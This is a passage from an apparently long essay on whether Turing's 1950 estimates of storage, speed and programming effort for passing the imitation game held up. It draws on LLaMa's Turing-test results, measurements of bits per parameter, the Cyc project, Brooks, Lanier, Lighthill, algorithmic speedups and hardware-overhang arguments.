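LLaMa also needs far more speed than Turing expected. A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each of LLaMa's parameters, or roughly 8 × 10^11 operations. A machine that performed a thousand operations a second, faster than the Manchester computer of 1950, would need 26 years to produce a single token. Producing about one token per second, roughly the pace at which people type, takes about 8 × 10^11 operations a second, plus the operations needed to process the interrogator's messages.

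Modern hardware manages this so easily that Jones and Bergen delayed the machines' replies, with longer delays for longer messages. The required speed is also well below 10^14 operations a second, the estimate based on one operation a second for each synapse, though the machine only has to chat and doesn't control a body. Turing was therefore wrong that the computers of 1950 were fast enough for this program, but he could still be right if another program needed much less arithmetic.

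### How much a parameter holds

A network that stores each parameter in 16 bits may have learned less than 16 bits of information per parameter. To measure how much it has learned, researchers need training data whose information content they know exactly. Ordinary text is unsuitable because a network can predict much of it from general patterns without remembering the particular passage.

For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used a program to generate biographies of imaginary people. It gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, all chosen independently at random. There were 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and two pronouns. The base-two logarithm of the product of these numbers gives the information in each biography, about 48 bits, not counting the name.

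One study trained networks of different sizes on different numbers of biographies. It used each network's accuracy to calculate the fewest bits the network could be storing, then divided by its number of parameters. The result levelled off at about two bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with 100 million parameters could learn the details of around four million people. To store that much, a network had to be shown each fact about 1,000 times in training, and with only 100 exposures it stored about one bit per parameter.

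Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained networks on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a set of 2,048. A random choice among 2,048 carries 11 bits, so a string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A trained network that gives a high probability to each correct next token can be used to compress a string to fewer than 704 bits, and the number of bits saved across all the strings measures how much the network has memorised.

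Morris and colleagues trained networks on larger and larger sets of strings, and the amount memorised rose until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One network with 6.86 million parameters memorised about 2.5 × 10^7 bits, the equivalent of about 36,000 strings. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra storage was not used for memorising. The researchers describe their figures as lower bounds because training may not find the best parameter settings.

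The two results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a network could use to answer questions, such as someone's birthday, while Morris and colleagues counted anything that made the random strings easier to predict. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the results into a range of two to four bits per parameter and uses the relationship between a model's size and its knowledge to estimate the undisclosed sizes of some models.

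More recently, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues disputed the idea of a fixed rate in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026). They trained very small networks on between 45 and 49,920 random facts, with up to 40,000 exposures to each. They argue that earlier researchers trained too briefly and tuned too little. In their experiment, the width of the smallest network that learned every fact grew only logarithmically with the number of facts.

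This does not mean that storage can grow so slowly. Basareh and colleagues separately counted the table that holds a list of numbers for each name and relation, and in their experiments it grew with the number of facts. Turing's definition would include the table. Better training also cannot make a 16-bit parameter hold more than 16 bits.

These measurements make it possible to say what size of network Turing's 10^9 bits would allow. If he had meant 10^9 bits of learned information, the network could have 500 million parameters at two bits each, or about 280 million at 3.6. But he was talking about the whole store, so the limit is much tighter. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested what happens when each parameter takes up less room. Rounding the parameters to eight bits cost nothing, but rounding them to four cut what they held to 0.7 bits each. Applying their rates to a store of 10^9 bits gives:

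| Storage per parameter | Parameters that fit | Knowledge they could hold |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 62.5 million | 125 million bits |
| 8 bits | 125 million | 250 million bits |
| 4 bits | 250 million | 175 million bits |

Even at eight bits per parameter, Turing's store would hold only a network the size of the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It would also need room for the program that runs the network.

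Storage and speed are partly separate requirements, because a machine can store more without doing proportionally more arithmetic. Allen-Zhu and Li tested networks that divide many of their parameters among 32 groups and use only a few groups for each token. These networks used just 8.8 per cent of their parameters at a time, yet ordinary networks stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge. A design like this could cut the operations needed per token without a similar cut in stored knowledge.

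### Enough storage and the least storage

LLaMa's results show that 6.5 × 10^12 bits can be enough to pass as human in five or fifteen minutes of typed conversation with ordinary people, though far fewer might also be enough. Jones and Bergen tried seven language models and five sets of instructions in a preliminary study and kept the combinations that did best, rather than looking for the smallest model that could pass.

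Much of what LLaMa stores is probably irrelevant to the game. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 1.4 × 10^10 bits of knowledge. At two bits per parameter, LLaMa could hold nearly 60 times that. The interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Their verdicts were also unusually accurate when they judged a player to be human because the player did not know something, so a machine that knows too much has to hide some of its knowledge.

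Training on a broad mixture of text may waste storage too. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training text was useless, networks stored about 20 times less of the useful material if each useful fact appeared only 100 times. Putting a special token at the start of the useful passages reduced the loss to a factor of two. A model trained only on the material needed for conversation might therefore be much smaller than LLaMa, although nobody has a list of that material.

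Repeating the test with the same persona on smaller and smaller models, and on copies with fewer bits per parameter, would find the smallest model that passes with current training methods. If a network of 62.5 million parameters failed, Turing's figure could still be right, because a different program might pass using the same 10^9 bits.

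## Why programming was judged the main obstacle

Even if a store of 10^9 bits could hold a program for the imitation game, somebody would still have to write it. Turing thought writing it was most of the work, and concluded that "the problem is mainly one of programming".

### Sixty workers for fifty years

Turing estimated the work from his own output of about a thousand digits of program a day. He reckoned that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Sixty people working at that rate without a day off would write 21.9 million digits a year, or about 1.1 × 10^9 over the fifty years.

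The total is almost exactly the storage Turing thought the game required. He therefore seems to have based the program's length on the size of the store, assuming that people would fill all of it by hand with instructions and facts. The match also suggests that he was counting binary digits, in which case a day's thousand digits would make about thirty instructions of the kind he used as an example.

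If the program has to fill the store, better hardware means more work for the programmers. Filling 10^10 bits, the lowest estimate Turing quoted for the brain, would take 600 workers, and filling 10^15 bits, the highest, would take 60 million. But a program can be much smaller than the store, so 10^9 digits is an upper limit on the program for a machine with a store of that size. On the other hand, Turing allowed nothing for mistakes, or for the time sixty people would spend making their parts of the program fit together.

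Turing probably didn't mean his estimate of the programming work as a plan. Immediately after giving it, he said that a quicker method seemed desirable, and he suggested writing a much smaller program, the child machine, and teaching it the rest.

### A treatise written on a desert island

In his 1951 talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing explained why a bigger computer would not be enough. Imitating a more complicated machine takes a larger computer but not a more complicated one, because the extra complication goes into the program. He compared this to two men writing their autobiographies. The one with the more eventful life needs more paper and also has to think harder about what to say.

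Turing said that programming a computer to behave like a brain was something like writing a treatise about family life on Mars while on a desert island. The writer could not get enough paper, which stood for storage, and would not know what to put on it anyway. Turing thought that getting paper would only ever be a technical or financial problem, even on the island. Deciding what to say was "more fundamental", and it would be harder still for someone who knew nothing about the subject.

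The analogy distinguishes two difficulties that are both called programming. One is volume, as with the man who knows what happened in his eventful life but has a lot to write down. Someone writing a treatise on Mars, even a short one, has the other difficulty, which is not knowing what to write. Extra workers help with volume, and a manager can predict from their output when they will finish, as Turing did. They help much less with ignorance, because sixty people who know nothing about Mars can hardly describe it better than one.

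More storage does not directly reduce the amount of writing programmers must do or the knowledge they need, but it can let them trade one difficulty for the other. For example, Block's imaginary team needed no theory of conversation but had to write some 10^750 replies.

Turing's 1950 calculation covers only the amount of programming needed, but in the talk he mainly emphasized researchers' lack of knowledge. He agreed with people who objected to the phrase "electronic brain" because nobody yet knew how to program a computer to behave like a brain. Researchers had plenty of ideas, he said, but could not tell which ones mattered. He compared them to a detective at the start of a case, when any trifle may turn out to be a clue.

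### Missing programs and missing ideas

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) came to a similar judgement in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They conceded that computers might lack the speed and memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought "the major obstacle" was people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they already had.

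One of the four, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, had worked on the design of the IBM 701, a large computer then in wide use, so the group knew what the hardware could do. They gave no calculation to support their claim that programming was the main obstacle. The claim follows fairly naturally from their starting conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. If so, the obstacle is the lack of such a description.

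The size of their project suggests that McCarthy and colleagues saw the main difficulty as not knowing how to write the programs, rather than the amount of programming required. The project was ten people working for two months, which is less than two person-years, compared with 3,000 in Turing's estimate. They still expected a significant advance on at least one of their problems, which included getting machines to use language and form concepts.

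In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), McCarthy wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them", the same position he had taken against Moravec in 1976. The 2007 paper noted that some programs could do things that children normally learn only as teenagers, but nobody could write programs for some of the things that two-year-olds do. McCarthy concluded that programs had the abilities whose mechanisms their designers understood.

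That unevenness is good evidence against a general shortage of speed or memory. But it would also appear if what two-year-olds do, such as recognising objects, took far more computation than what teenagers learn at school.

Nobody can use a rate of output to predict when a missing idea will arrive. In *AI: The Second Wave* (1987), a set of answers for an interview, McCarthy said that the field had conceptual problems that nobody had even formulated. Asked how long it would be before programs reached human-level intelligence, he answered "between 5 and 500 years", a range so wide that he was more or less declining to make a forecast. He added that it had taken a hundred years to get from Gregor Mendel's discovery of the basic rules of heredity to the genetic code.

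### What could have tested McCarthy's view

Someone could confirm that the computers of 1977 were fast enough by writing a program that ran on one of them and matched human performance. Refuting the claim is much harder because it would require some proof that no such program exists, and decades of failure show only that nobody has found one.

McCarthy also interpreted the successes of big computers as consistent with his view. He wrote that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to do as well as people, its designers do not understand the mechanisms that would do the job efficiently. His main example was chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, made up for a missing mechanism with many millions of times as much computation. McCarthy thought that people who understood how humans play could write equally good programs that did far less computation.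 He complained that chess programming had become a competition, and compared this to geneticists racing fruit flies instead of studying them.

McCarthy therefore took both a computer's failure and its success by heavy computation as signs of missing ideas. He could be right in both cases, but then neither result could count as evidence against his view. Better evidence would come from running newer programs on older computers. If the newer programs did much better than those written when the computers were in use, the earlier programmers had lacked ideas, at least for that task.

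McCarthy mentioned that a few people held the opposite view, that human-level intelligence needed no new ideas, only large numbers of programs of the existing kinds and vast collections of facts. Researchers could test this view more directly, because it implies that a large enough team should succeed given enough time.

### Cyc's plan for common sense

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began such a project, called Cyc, in 1984. He was reacting to the weaknesses of expert systems, programs built by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into rules. These interviews resemble Turing's description of programming, in which the programmer asks a human computer how the job is done.

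MYCIN, an expert system from 1974, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and suggested treatments. McCarthy wrote that it did better than practising doctors as long as users respected its limits, but it had no concept of a patient, a hospital or death. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later account of Cyc, describes a skin-disease program with the same weakness. It was useless outside its domain and lacked even the elementary knowledge that inanimate objects don't get diseases.

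Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, argued that a large store of everyday knowledge would make programs less likely to break down in unexpected situations. It would also make new knowledge easier to add, because a worker could copy a similar entry and edit it. They assumed that AI researchers had for years known enough about representing knowledge and drawing inferences to build such a store, but that "no one has sat down and done it". In effect, they were treating the difficulty as the amount of knowledge to be entered. Early in the article, they quoted McCarthy's statement that people understood commonsense facts and methods only very partially.

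They planned to start with about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, as different from one another as possible. They would translate each article's content into a formal language, then add the facts that its author expected readers to know already. A team of 10 to 50 people would then add the other 30,000 or so articles, mostly by copying and editing existing entries. Most of the entry on tigers, for example, would come from the entry on lions. Assuming each person finished one paragraph a day, they estimated that the work would take about 150 person-years.

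Short articles relied on a lot of unstated knowledge. The article on coke, the fuel, had three sentences, but to represent what a reader needed to know, the team had to record that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke, that a process usually uses up its fuel, and that industry makes things only if they are worth more than what goes into them. Even the statement that grebes have small wings had six possible meanings. For instance, the wings might be small in absolute terms, for a bird of that size, or compared with those of other water birds.

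In autumn 1985 each new article required dozens of new commonsense entries. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles. They wrote that it would be an interesting finding about common sense if the rate did not fall.

Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, explained why his team wrote this knowledge by hand instead of having a program learn it. If police arrest demonstrators "because they feared violence", readers take "they" to mean the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators. Lenat thought that statistics about words could not settle such questions, while a little knowledge about police and demonstrators made them trivial. He therefore thought a program would need a great deal of knowledge before it could learn by reading, and that people would have to write the first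 million rules. He expected the program to start gathering knowledge for itself in the mid-1990s.

### The volume Cyc's team wrote

In a progress report also called *CYC*, Lenat and Guha (1990) gave reasons the project might finish within another five years. By 1995 the team had put in about a hundred person-years and written about a million rules, using a vocabulary of about 100,000 basic concepts. That is roughly forty rules per person per working day, not far from the thirty instructions a day implied by Turing's calculation.

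Lenat's company, Cycorp, carried on for decades. Cognitive World published Lenat's count of 15 million items, most of them general, such as "If you own something, you own all its parts". Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) reports tens of millions of rules. Liu's *Cyc*, a 2025 obituary for the project, gives the largest totals, including a cost of 200 million dollars. The table compares the plans with what the team did.

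| | Person-years | Amount written |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's sum, 1950 | 3,000 | about 10^9 bits |
| Cyc's plan, 1985 | about 150 | about 30,000 encyclopedia articles |
| Lenat's estimate, 1986 | at least 1,000, probably twice that | at least 250,000 rules |
| Cyc by 1995 | about 100 | about 1 million rules |
| Cyc according to Liu | 2,000 | 30 million rules |

Cyc can be compared with Turing's estimate by roughly converting its rules to bits. Choosing one concept from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000). If an average rule combines five concepts, it takes about 85 bits, and 30 million rules take about 2.5 × 10^9 bits. Five is a guess, but even with three concepts per rule the total would be 1.5 × 10^9 bits. Lenat's team therefore wrote at least as much as Turing expected of his sixty workers, in about two-thirds of the person-years.

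By 1995 the team had prototypes that used this knowledge. One searched company records for absurdities, such as employees hired before they were born or listed as their own emergency contacts. Another helped users fill in a table from several databases without knowing how each one stored its data. Lenat also expected Cyc to catch errors that spell checkers miss, such as a boy resting his toes on a wooden "sock" instead of a dock.

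MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) presented Cyc as ready for practical use after 31 years. Its examples of Cyc's knowledge included that Isaac Newton is dead and that a dropped apple falls. Such facts are useful to a program, but knowing them is far from matching human performance. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence. Outsiders also had little to judge it by, because it never performed on the public benchmarks that other researchers used.

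### Why Cyc fell short

Lenat's own estimate from 1986 counts against the explanation that Cyc only needed more knowledge. He was nearly right about the labour, but his team eventually wrote more than a hundred times his minimum number of rules without getting the result he wanted. He could always answer that Cyc needed still more, and nobody can rule this out, because nobody knows how many facts common sense contains. McCarthy's description of Cyc's collection as "large but spotty" is also partly a complaint about gaps, which more workers could have filled.

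McCarthy thought the field needed new ideas about commonsense reasoning as well as more facts, and the experience of Lenat and his colleagues supports him. They began with a format that listed the properties of one thing at a time. It was awkward for saying that Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio, or that one country believes another wants something, so they moved to a more expressive logic.

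The team also gave each rule a number for how certain it was, but later dropped the numbers. Nobody really knew the probabilities, and having dozens of people make them up for hundreds of thousands of rules would have been unmanageable. The team also found that most commonsense rules hold only in certain contexts. For example, people can usually see one another's noses but not one another's hearts, except that they can't see noses in total darkness and can see a heart during heart surgery. All of these problems arose because the team didn't know what to write, although they had assumed that the field already understood enough.

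Filling such a gap can also reduce the number of rules needed. Cyc has entries for about a thousand occupations. Writing a separate rule for each pair, such as that surgeons are rarely masons or that doctors are rarely plumbers, would take about a million rules. Lenat's team instead wrote one general rule that someone in one occupation is unlikely to be in another, unless one is a special case of the other. For this reason, Lenat called the exact number of rules a red herring. The amount of work also depends on how well the writers understand the subject.

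Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, thought the problem was the choice of logic itself. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he called Cyc a "magnificent experiment" that showed that representing the world takes more than logic. He admitted that he had never managed to use Cyc, so he was judging its approach rather than the results of any test.

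Liu partly blames Cycorp's secrecy and its limited contact with other researchers. This probably made mistakes harder to find, but it does not explain why Cycorp's own staff, who had full access, could not get the system to learn on its own. Some researchers still think a more open project could be worthwhile. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), which came out of a workshop of more than 50 people, recommends an open infrastructure for sharing knowledge modules and using them in practical applications.

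Cyc's team set out to handle the volume of knowledge a program would need, but the obstacle seems to have been ignorance. This was not quite the ignorance in Turing's analogy, where someone writing a treatise on Mars lacks the facts. Everyone at Cyc knew that a person can't be in two places at once, and Lenat and colleagues had counted on introspection to supply such facts. But someone can know a fact without knowing what form a program needs it in, or how the program should pick it out from millions of others when it matters. People pick out relevant facts all the time without being able to say how.

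Lenat was also wrong that hand-written knowledge had to come first. In 1985 his team dismissed giving a program the text of an encyclopedia, because programs then could extract almost nothing from it. Neural networks trained on ordinary text can now identify who feared violence in the sentence about the police, without a hand-written rule about police or demonstrators.

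## Fast hardware growth and slow software improvement

Between 1985 and 1995, while Lenat's team wrote its first million rules, the computing power a dollar could buy grew roughly three hundredfold. Contrasts like this suggested that, because hardware improves exponentially and software does not, machines will eventually have enough hardware but still lack the necessary programs. Programming would then be the limit, even if it was not at the start.

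The argument assumes that AI researchers get the faster machines and that their workloads grow more slowly than the machines' speed. It also assumes that software improves slowly, but whether it does depends on what one measures.

### Computing per dollar

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, plotted the computing power and cost of 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. Computing power doubled about every two years from the 1950s through the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. Those rates compound to a more than three-billion-fold increase from 1950 to 2000. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, reports that the price of a single transistor fell from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970.

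AI researchers saw very little of this growth in computing power between 1960 and 1990. In the mid-1960s, defence money gave them access to $10 million supercomputers. They had million-dollar machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Falling budgets cancelled out falling prices, so the power available to any one AI program stayed near one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) throughout. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec contrasted this with the weapons laboratories, which kept buying new supercomputers. On a 1 MIPS machine, a single camera image filled the memory, and a serious analysis of it took hours. In the ten years after 1990, the computing power of research robots rose from 1 MIPS to about 1,000.

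Comparing thirty years of hardware growth with thirty years of disappointing AI therefore means counting hardware that AI programs did not have. The field as a whole benefited because there were many more machines and more people could try out ideas, but no single program could do much more computing than before. Moravec pointed out that computers began to recognise speech and steer cars across the country soon after the stall ended. The timing supports him, but programmers also had better methods by the 1990s, and timing alone cannot separate the effects of hardware and methods.

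### Brooks on essential and accidental difficulty

In *No Silver Bullet*, Frederick Brooks (1987, first published in 1986) tried to explain why software costs do not fall the way hardware costs do. He thought software seemed slow to improve only because hardware had improved unusually fast. No other technology in history, he argued, had improved its performance for the price a millionfold in thirty years, and almost any other kind of work looks stagnant by comparison. (Moravec's rates give a factor of about 70,000 for the same thirty years, which is still extraordinary.)

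Brooks borrowed Aristotle's distinction between the essential and the accidental to classify the difficulties of software. The essential difficulties are working out a precise structure of interlocking concepts and testing whether it is right. The accidental ones come from the tools available at the time. In a payroll program, deciding what happens when someone changes jobs mid-month is an essential difficulty, while keeping track of where the salary is stored in memory is an accidental one.

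Brooks argued that the great advances in programming had all removed accidental difficulties. High-level languages let programmers write something closer to ordinary formulas and leave the machine's details to another program. Most observers thought this made programmers at least five times as productive, which would have cut the fifty years that Turing allowed his sixty programmers to ten. But people can remove a given difficulty only once. Brooks made the same point about time-sharing, which let programmers get results from a shared computer at once instead of waiting for a batch of jobs to finish. Once the delay drops below about a tenth of a second, users stop noticing it, so shortening it further doesn't help them.

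If accidental difficulties take up a fraction *a* of the work, removing all of them multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*). A programmer who spends half the time on them can become at most twice as productive, and a tenfold gain is possible only if they take up at least nine-tenths of the time. Brooks doubted that they took up that much, and he predicted that no single development in the following decade would bring a tenfold improvement, though he expected steady work on many fronts to add up to one eventually. By comparison, hardware that doubles every 18 months improves tenfold in five years.

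Brooks also did not expect artificial intelligence to make programming much easier, because the hard part was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". This closely resembles Turing's complaint about the treatise on Mars. Brooks had no measurement of how much of the work was accidental, so he based the limit he set on experience and judgement. That limit also applies only to programs whose contents people have to work out for themselves.

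### Lanier on brittle programs

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, though people often use the name for the growth of computing power in general. In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) suggested that software could even get worse as hardware improves. He described a "reverse Moore's Law", under which software becomes slower and more bloated until it uses up the power that new processors add.

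His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching. Around 1990 it took an hour. Ten years later his laptop was far faster, but he had to leave the program running overnight.

Part of the explanation is that the work often grows faster than the data. A program that compares every file with every other does about a million times as much work when the number of files grows a thousandfold. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates. If a new disc holds a thousand times as much as the old one but the computer can read it only a hundred times as fast, reading the whole disc takes ten times as long, however good the processor is.

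Lanier put more weight on what he called brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", so one small mismatch can stop a whole program. Large programs also accumulate old code written for other purposes, and programmers have to deal with every incompatibility. Ten components can conflict in 45 pairs, and a hundred in 4,950. Programmers could make their successors' work easier by planning ahead, but Lanier thought that fast-improving processors pushed companies to release new versions too quickly to leave time for it.

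The later program in the indexing example was presumably indexing far more files, which weakens the comparison. Lanier admitted that he was not being entirely fair, and that speech recognition, translation and large databases had all improved. He also left open whether unwieldy software was due to human error or to the nature of software, and called this the most important question about forecasts like Moravec's. He was firmer in saying that he saw no evidence that hardware growth would overcome these problems without new ideas. That is a reason to doubt that a much bigger Cyc would have worked, but it has little bearing on tasks for which a short program might be enough.

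### Lighthill on combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to review AI research. His conclusions, published as the *Lighthill Report* (1973), badly damaged the field's standing in Britain. He singled out researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of AI's disappointments. The number of ways to combine the items in a program's knowledge base grows explosively with the number of items. In theorem proving, Lighthill wrote, this growth rapidly cancelled out any advantage from more powerful computers.

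Suppose a program looks for a solution by trying every sequence of steps, with ten options at each step. Looking six steps ahead means examining 10^6 cases, and looking nine steps ahead means examining 10^9. A machine a thousand times faster can therefore search only three steps further in the same time. In general, if each step multiplies the cases by *b*, a machine that is *s* times faster gains log *s* / log *b* steps. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a thousandfold speedup adds slightly less than two moves to the search. Even the three-billionfold growth in computing per dollar between 1950 and 2000 would add fewer than ten steps with ten options each.

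Lighthill saw researchers turning to heuristics as a remedy. By heuristics he meant programs that store a large amount of human knowledge about the kind of problem at hand. For example, a person might supply an estimate of how close each position is to the goal, so that the program can ignore the unpromising ones. If a rule of thumb safely discards seven of the ten options at each step, twelve steps produce only 3^12 cases, or about 530,000. A machine that could look six steps ahead can now look twelve ahead. Without the rule, that would require a machine a million times faster, or thirty years of hardware progress at one doubling every 18 months.

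Lighthill argued that the need for heuristics weakened the more ambitious claims for AI, because people supplied the knowledge in them. His argument supports the view that programming is the limit, since faster hardware alone achieves so little. But if one good heuristic can improve performance as much as thirty years of hardware progress, software does not always improve slowly.

Some writers still use a version of the argument. According to a *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Whether linear gains are disappointing depends on the scale used to measure them. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply the expected odds of winning by about ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Gwern, a writer on technology,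 objects to the argument that mathematical results about explosive growth limit AI, arguing that those results hold only under particular conditions. Many of them concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, but a delivery company, for example, can use a route that is nearly the shortest.

### What algorithms gained

Brooks was writing about how much software a programmer can produce. A different measure is how much work software can do on a given machine, and the best records of this come from linear programming. A linear program is the problem of finding the best plan when the goal and the limits are all simple sums, such as deciding how many tables and chairs to make from a fixed supply of wood and labour. Mixed-integer programs also require some quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline buys. This brings back the combinatorial explosion, since the software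 may have to consider many combinations of whole numbers.

The optimisation researcher Martin Grötschel described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, a speedup of about 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. On these figures, the problem would have taken a month with the 1988 algorithm on a 2003 computer, and about 17 hours with the 2003 algorithm on a 1988 computer.

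Average gains are smaller than the gain on that one problem. In a passage that the mathematician John D. Cook quotes, Bixby (2002) credited machines and algorithms with each making linear programming about a thousand times faster since 1987. For mixed-integer problems, *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that algorithms became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, slightly more than hardware did over nearly the same period. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes the same trend on a benchmark of 1,892 such problems, where successive releases of commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware.

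Hardware and algorithms have both since improved more slowly. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) found that hardware made solvers only about 20 times faster in two decades. Better algorithms produced a larger speedup than that on mixed-integer problems but a smaller one on linear problems.

| Problems | Period | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
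| One linear production plan | 1988–2003 | 1,000 | 43,000 |
| Linear | 1987–2002 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mixed-integer | 1991–2015 | 570,000 (from 1993) | 780,000 |
| Linear | 2001–2020 | 20 | 9 |
| Mixed-integer | 2001–2020 | 20 | 50 |

The last two rows probably understate the algorithms' share. Newer programs solved many problems within seconds that older ones could not solve in any reasonable time, so no speed-up can be calculated for those problems.

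Fichte, Hecher and Szeider compared hardware and software progress more directly in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020). A SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false for each variable makes a logical formula true. With 100 variables there are 2^100 choices, or about 10^30, so a program that tried them all could handle only ten more variables on a machine a thousand times faster. The researchers ran modern programs on twenty-year-old computers and twenty-year-old programs on modern computers. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, according to the review in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Fichte and colleagues warn that hardware and software progress cannot be fully separated, because programmers design algorithms to exploit new hardware.

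These results are compatible with Brooks's because software can improve quickly even if the average programmer is no more productive than before. Once a few people find a better algorithm, everyone else can copy it with little effort.

But linear programming and SAT were favourable cases. The problems have exact definitions, a computer can check the answers, and in linear programming there was commercial demand for faster solutions. Researchers also started with a correct method and needed to make it faster. Apart from designs like Block's that no one could build, no program known in 1988 could have held a convincing conversation, even with 82 years to compute each reply. For tasks like that, the record of faster algorithms does not show how long it will take to write the first adequate program.

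### If the program arrives last

If hardware keeps improving while people search for the program, they will have more computing power to run it on the later they find it. Computing power that exceeds what a task needs but is unused for lack of a program is called a hardware overhang. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Carl Shulman and Sandberg (2010) considered the consequences of an overhang. They began with an argument, made by Moravec and others, that human-level AI would follow within about two decades once processors more powerful than the brain were cheap. Critics such as Lanier had disputed the assumption that the software would follow from the hardware.

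Anders Sandberg's own account of the work, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), partly supports the critics' view. Hardware had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. The long stall at 1 MIPS weakens this evidence, because AI programs got hardly any of the hardware growth in the first twenty of those years. Sandberg argued that new algorithms depend on rare insights and on experiments that have to be done in sequence, so ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot do what a thousand people do in ten. McCarthy used to joke, as Moravec remembered it, that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins", people too rare to hire in large numbers.

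Shulman and Sandberg considered whether the first human-level system might soon lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same work faster. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level system will need nearly all the computing power its builders can afford, so they can run few extra copies, and progress will at first be about as fast as hardware growth. If software is the limit, the builders may be able to run many copies at once, or one copy at very high speed. If computing power doubles every two years, a program that arrives twenty years after the hardware was sufficient will have about a thousand (2^10) times as much computing power as it needs.

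Software optimists should therefore expect human-level AI early, followed by fairly gradual change, while pessimists should expect it late, with sudden change. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition. He also considered the late case more dangerous, because years of disappointing results would leave societies unprepared. Salamon (2011) similarly reasoned that software-limited AI might run far faster than humans from the start, and said that most AI researchers at the time suspected software was the bottleneck.

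Since 2020, however, developers have trained the leading language models on some of the largest computing clusters available. This looks more like Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case, in which capable systems first appear at the limit of what their builders can afford. It does not fit the case in which plenty of hardware is already sitting unused when the software is finished, because companies bought much of this hardware specifically to train such models.

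Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case also leaves out the difference between training a model and running it. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as running does, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. If a cluster trains a model on ten trillion tokens in 100 days, it could in principle run the model for thirty trillion tokens in the next 100 days, enough for about 3.5 million copies that each produce one token per second. A real cluster would manage fewer, because producing text one token at a time uses the hardware less efficiently. Still, even when hardware limited a model's training, developers can have enough computing power to run many copies of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly argues that soon after developing AI systems that could do AI research by themselves,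 companies could run many times more of them than there are leading human researchers.

The size of the clusters shows that more computation helps current methods, but not that human performance requires so much. McCarthy would probably have taken their size as another sign of missing ideas. If someone found a method that needed a thousandth of the computation, the existing clusters would immediately become a hardware overhang.

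## Whether computing power can replace programming skill

If a better method can make up for having a thousand times less hardware, perhaps enough hardware can also make up for a missing method. In May 1976, Moravec, then a graduate student in McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford, argued that it largely could. McCarthy wrote back within weeks to disagree.

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) blamed AI's disappointing progress on computers that were about a million times too weak. He suspected that intelligence was easier to build than people assumed, because evolution had produced it more than once. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates had only a primitive nerve net, yet an octopus was filmed working out how to uncork a bowl with a lobster inside.

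### The gap between the PDP-10 and the brain

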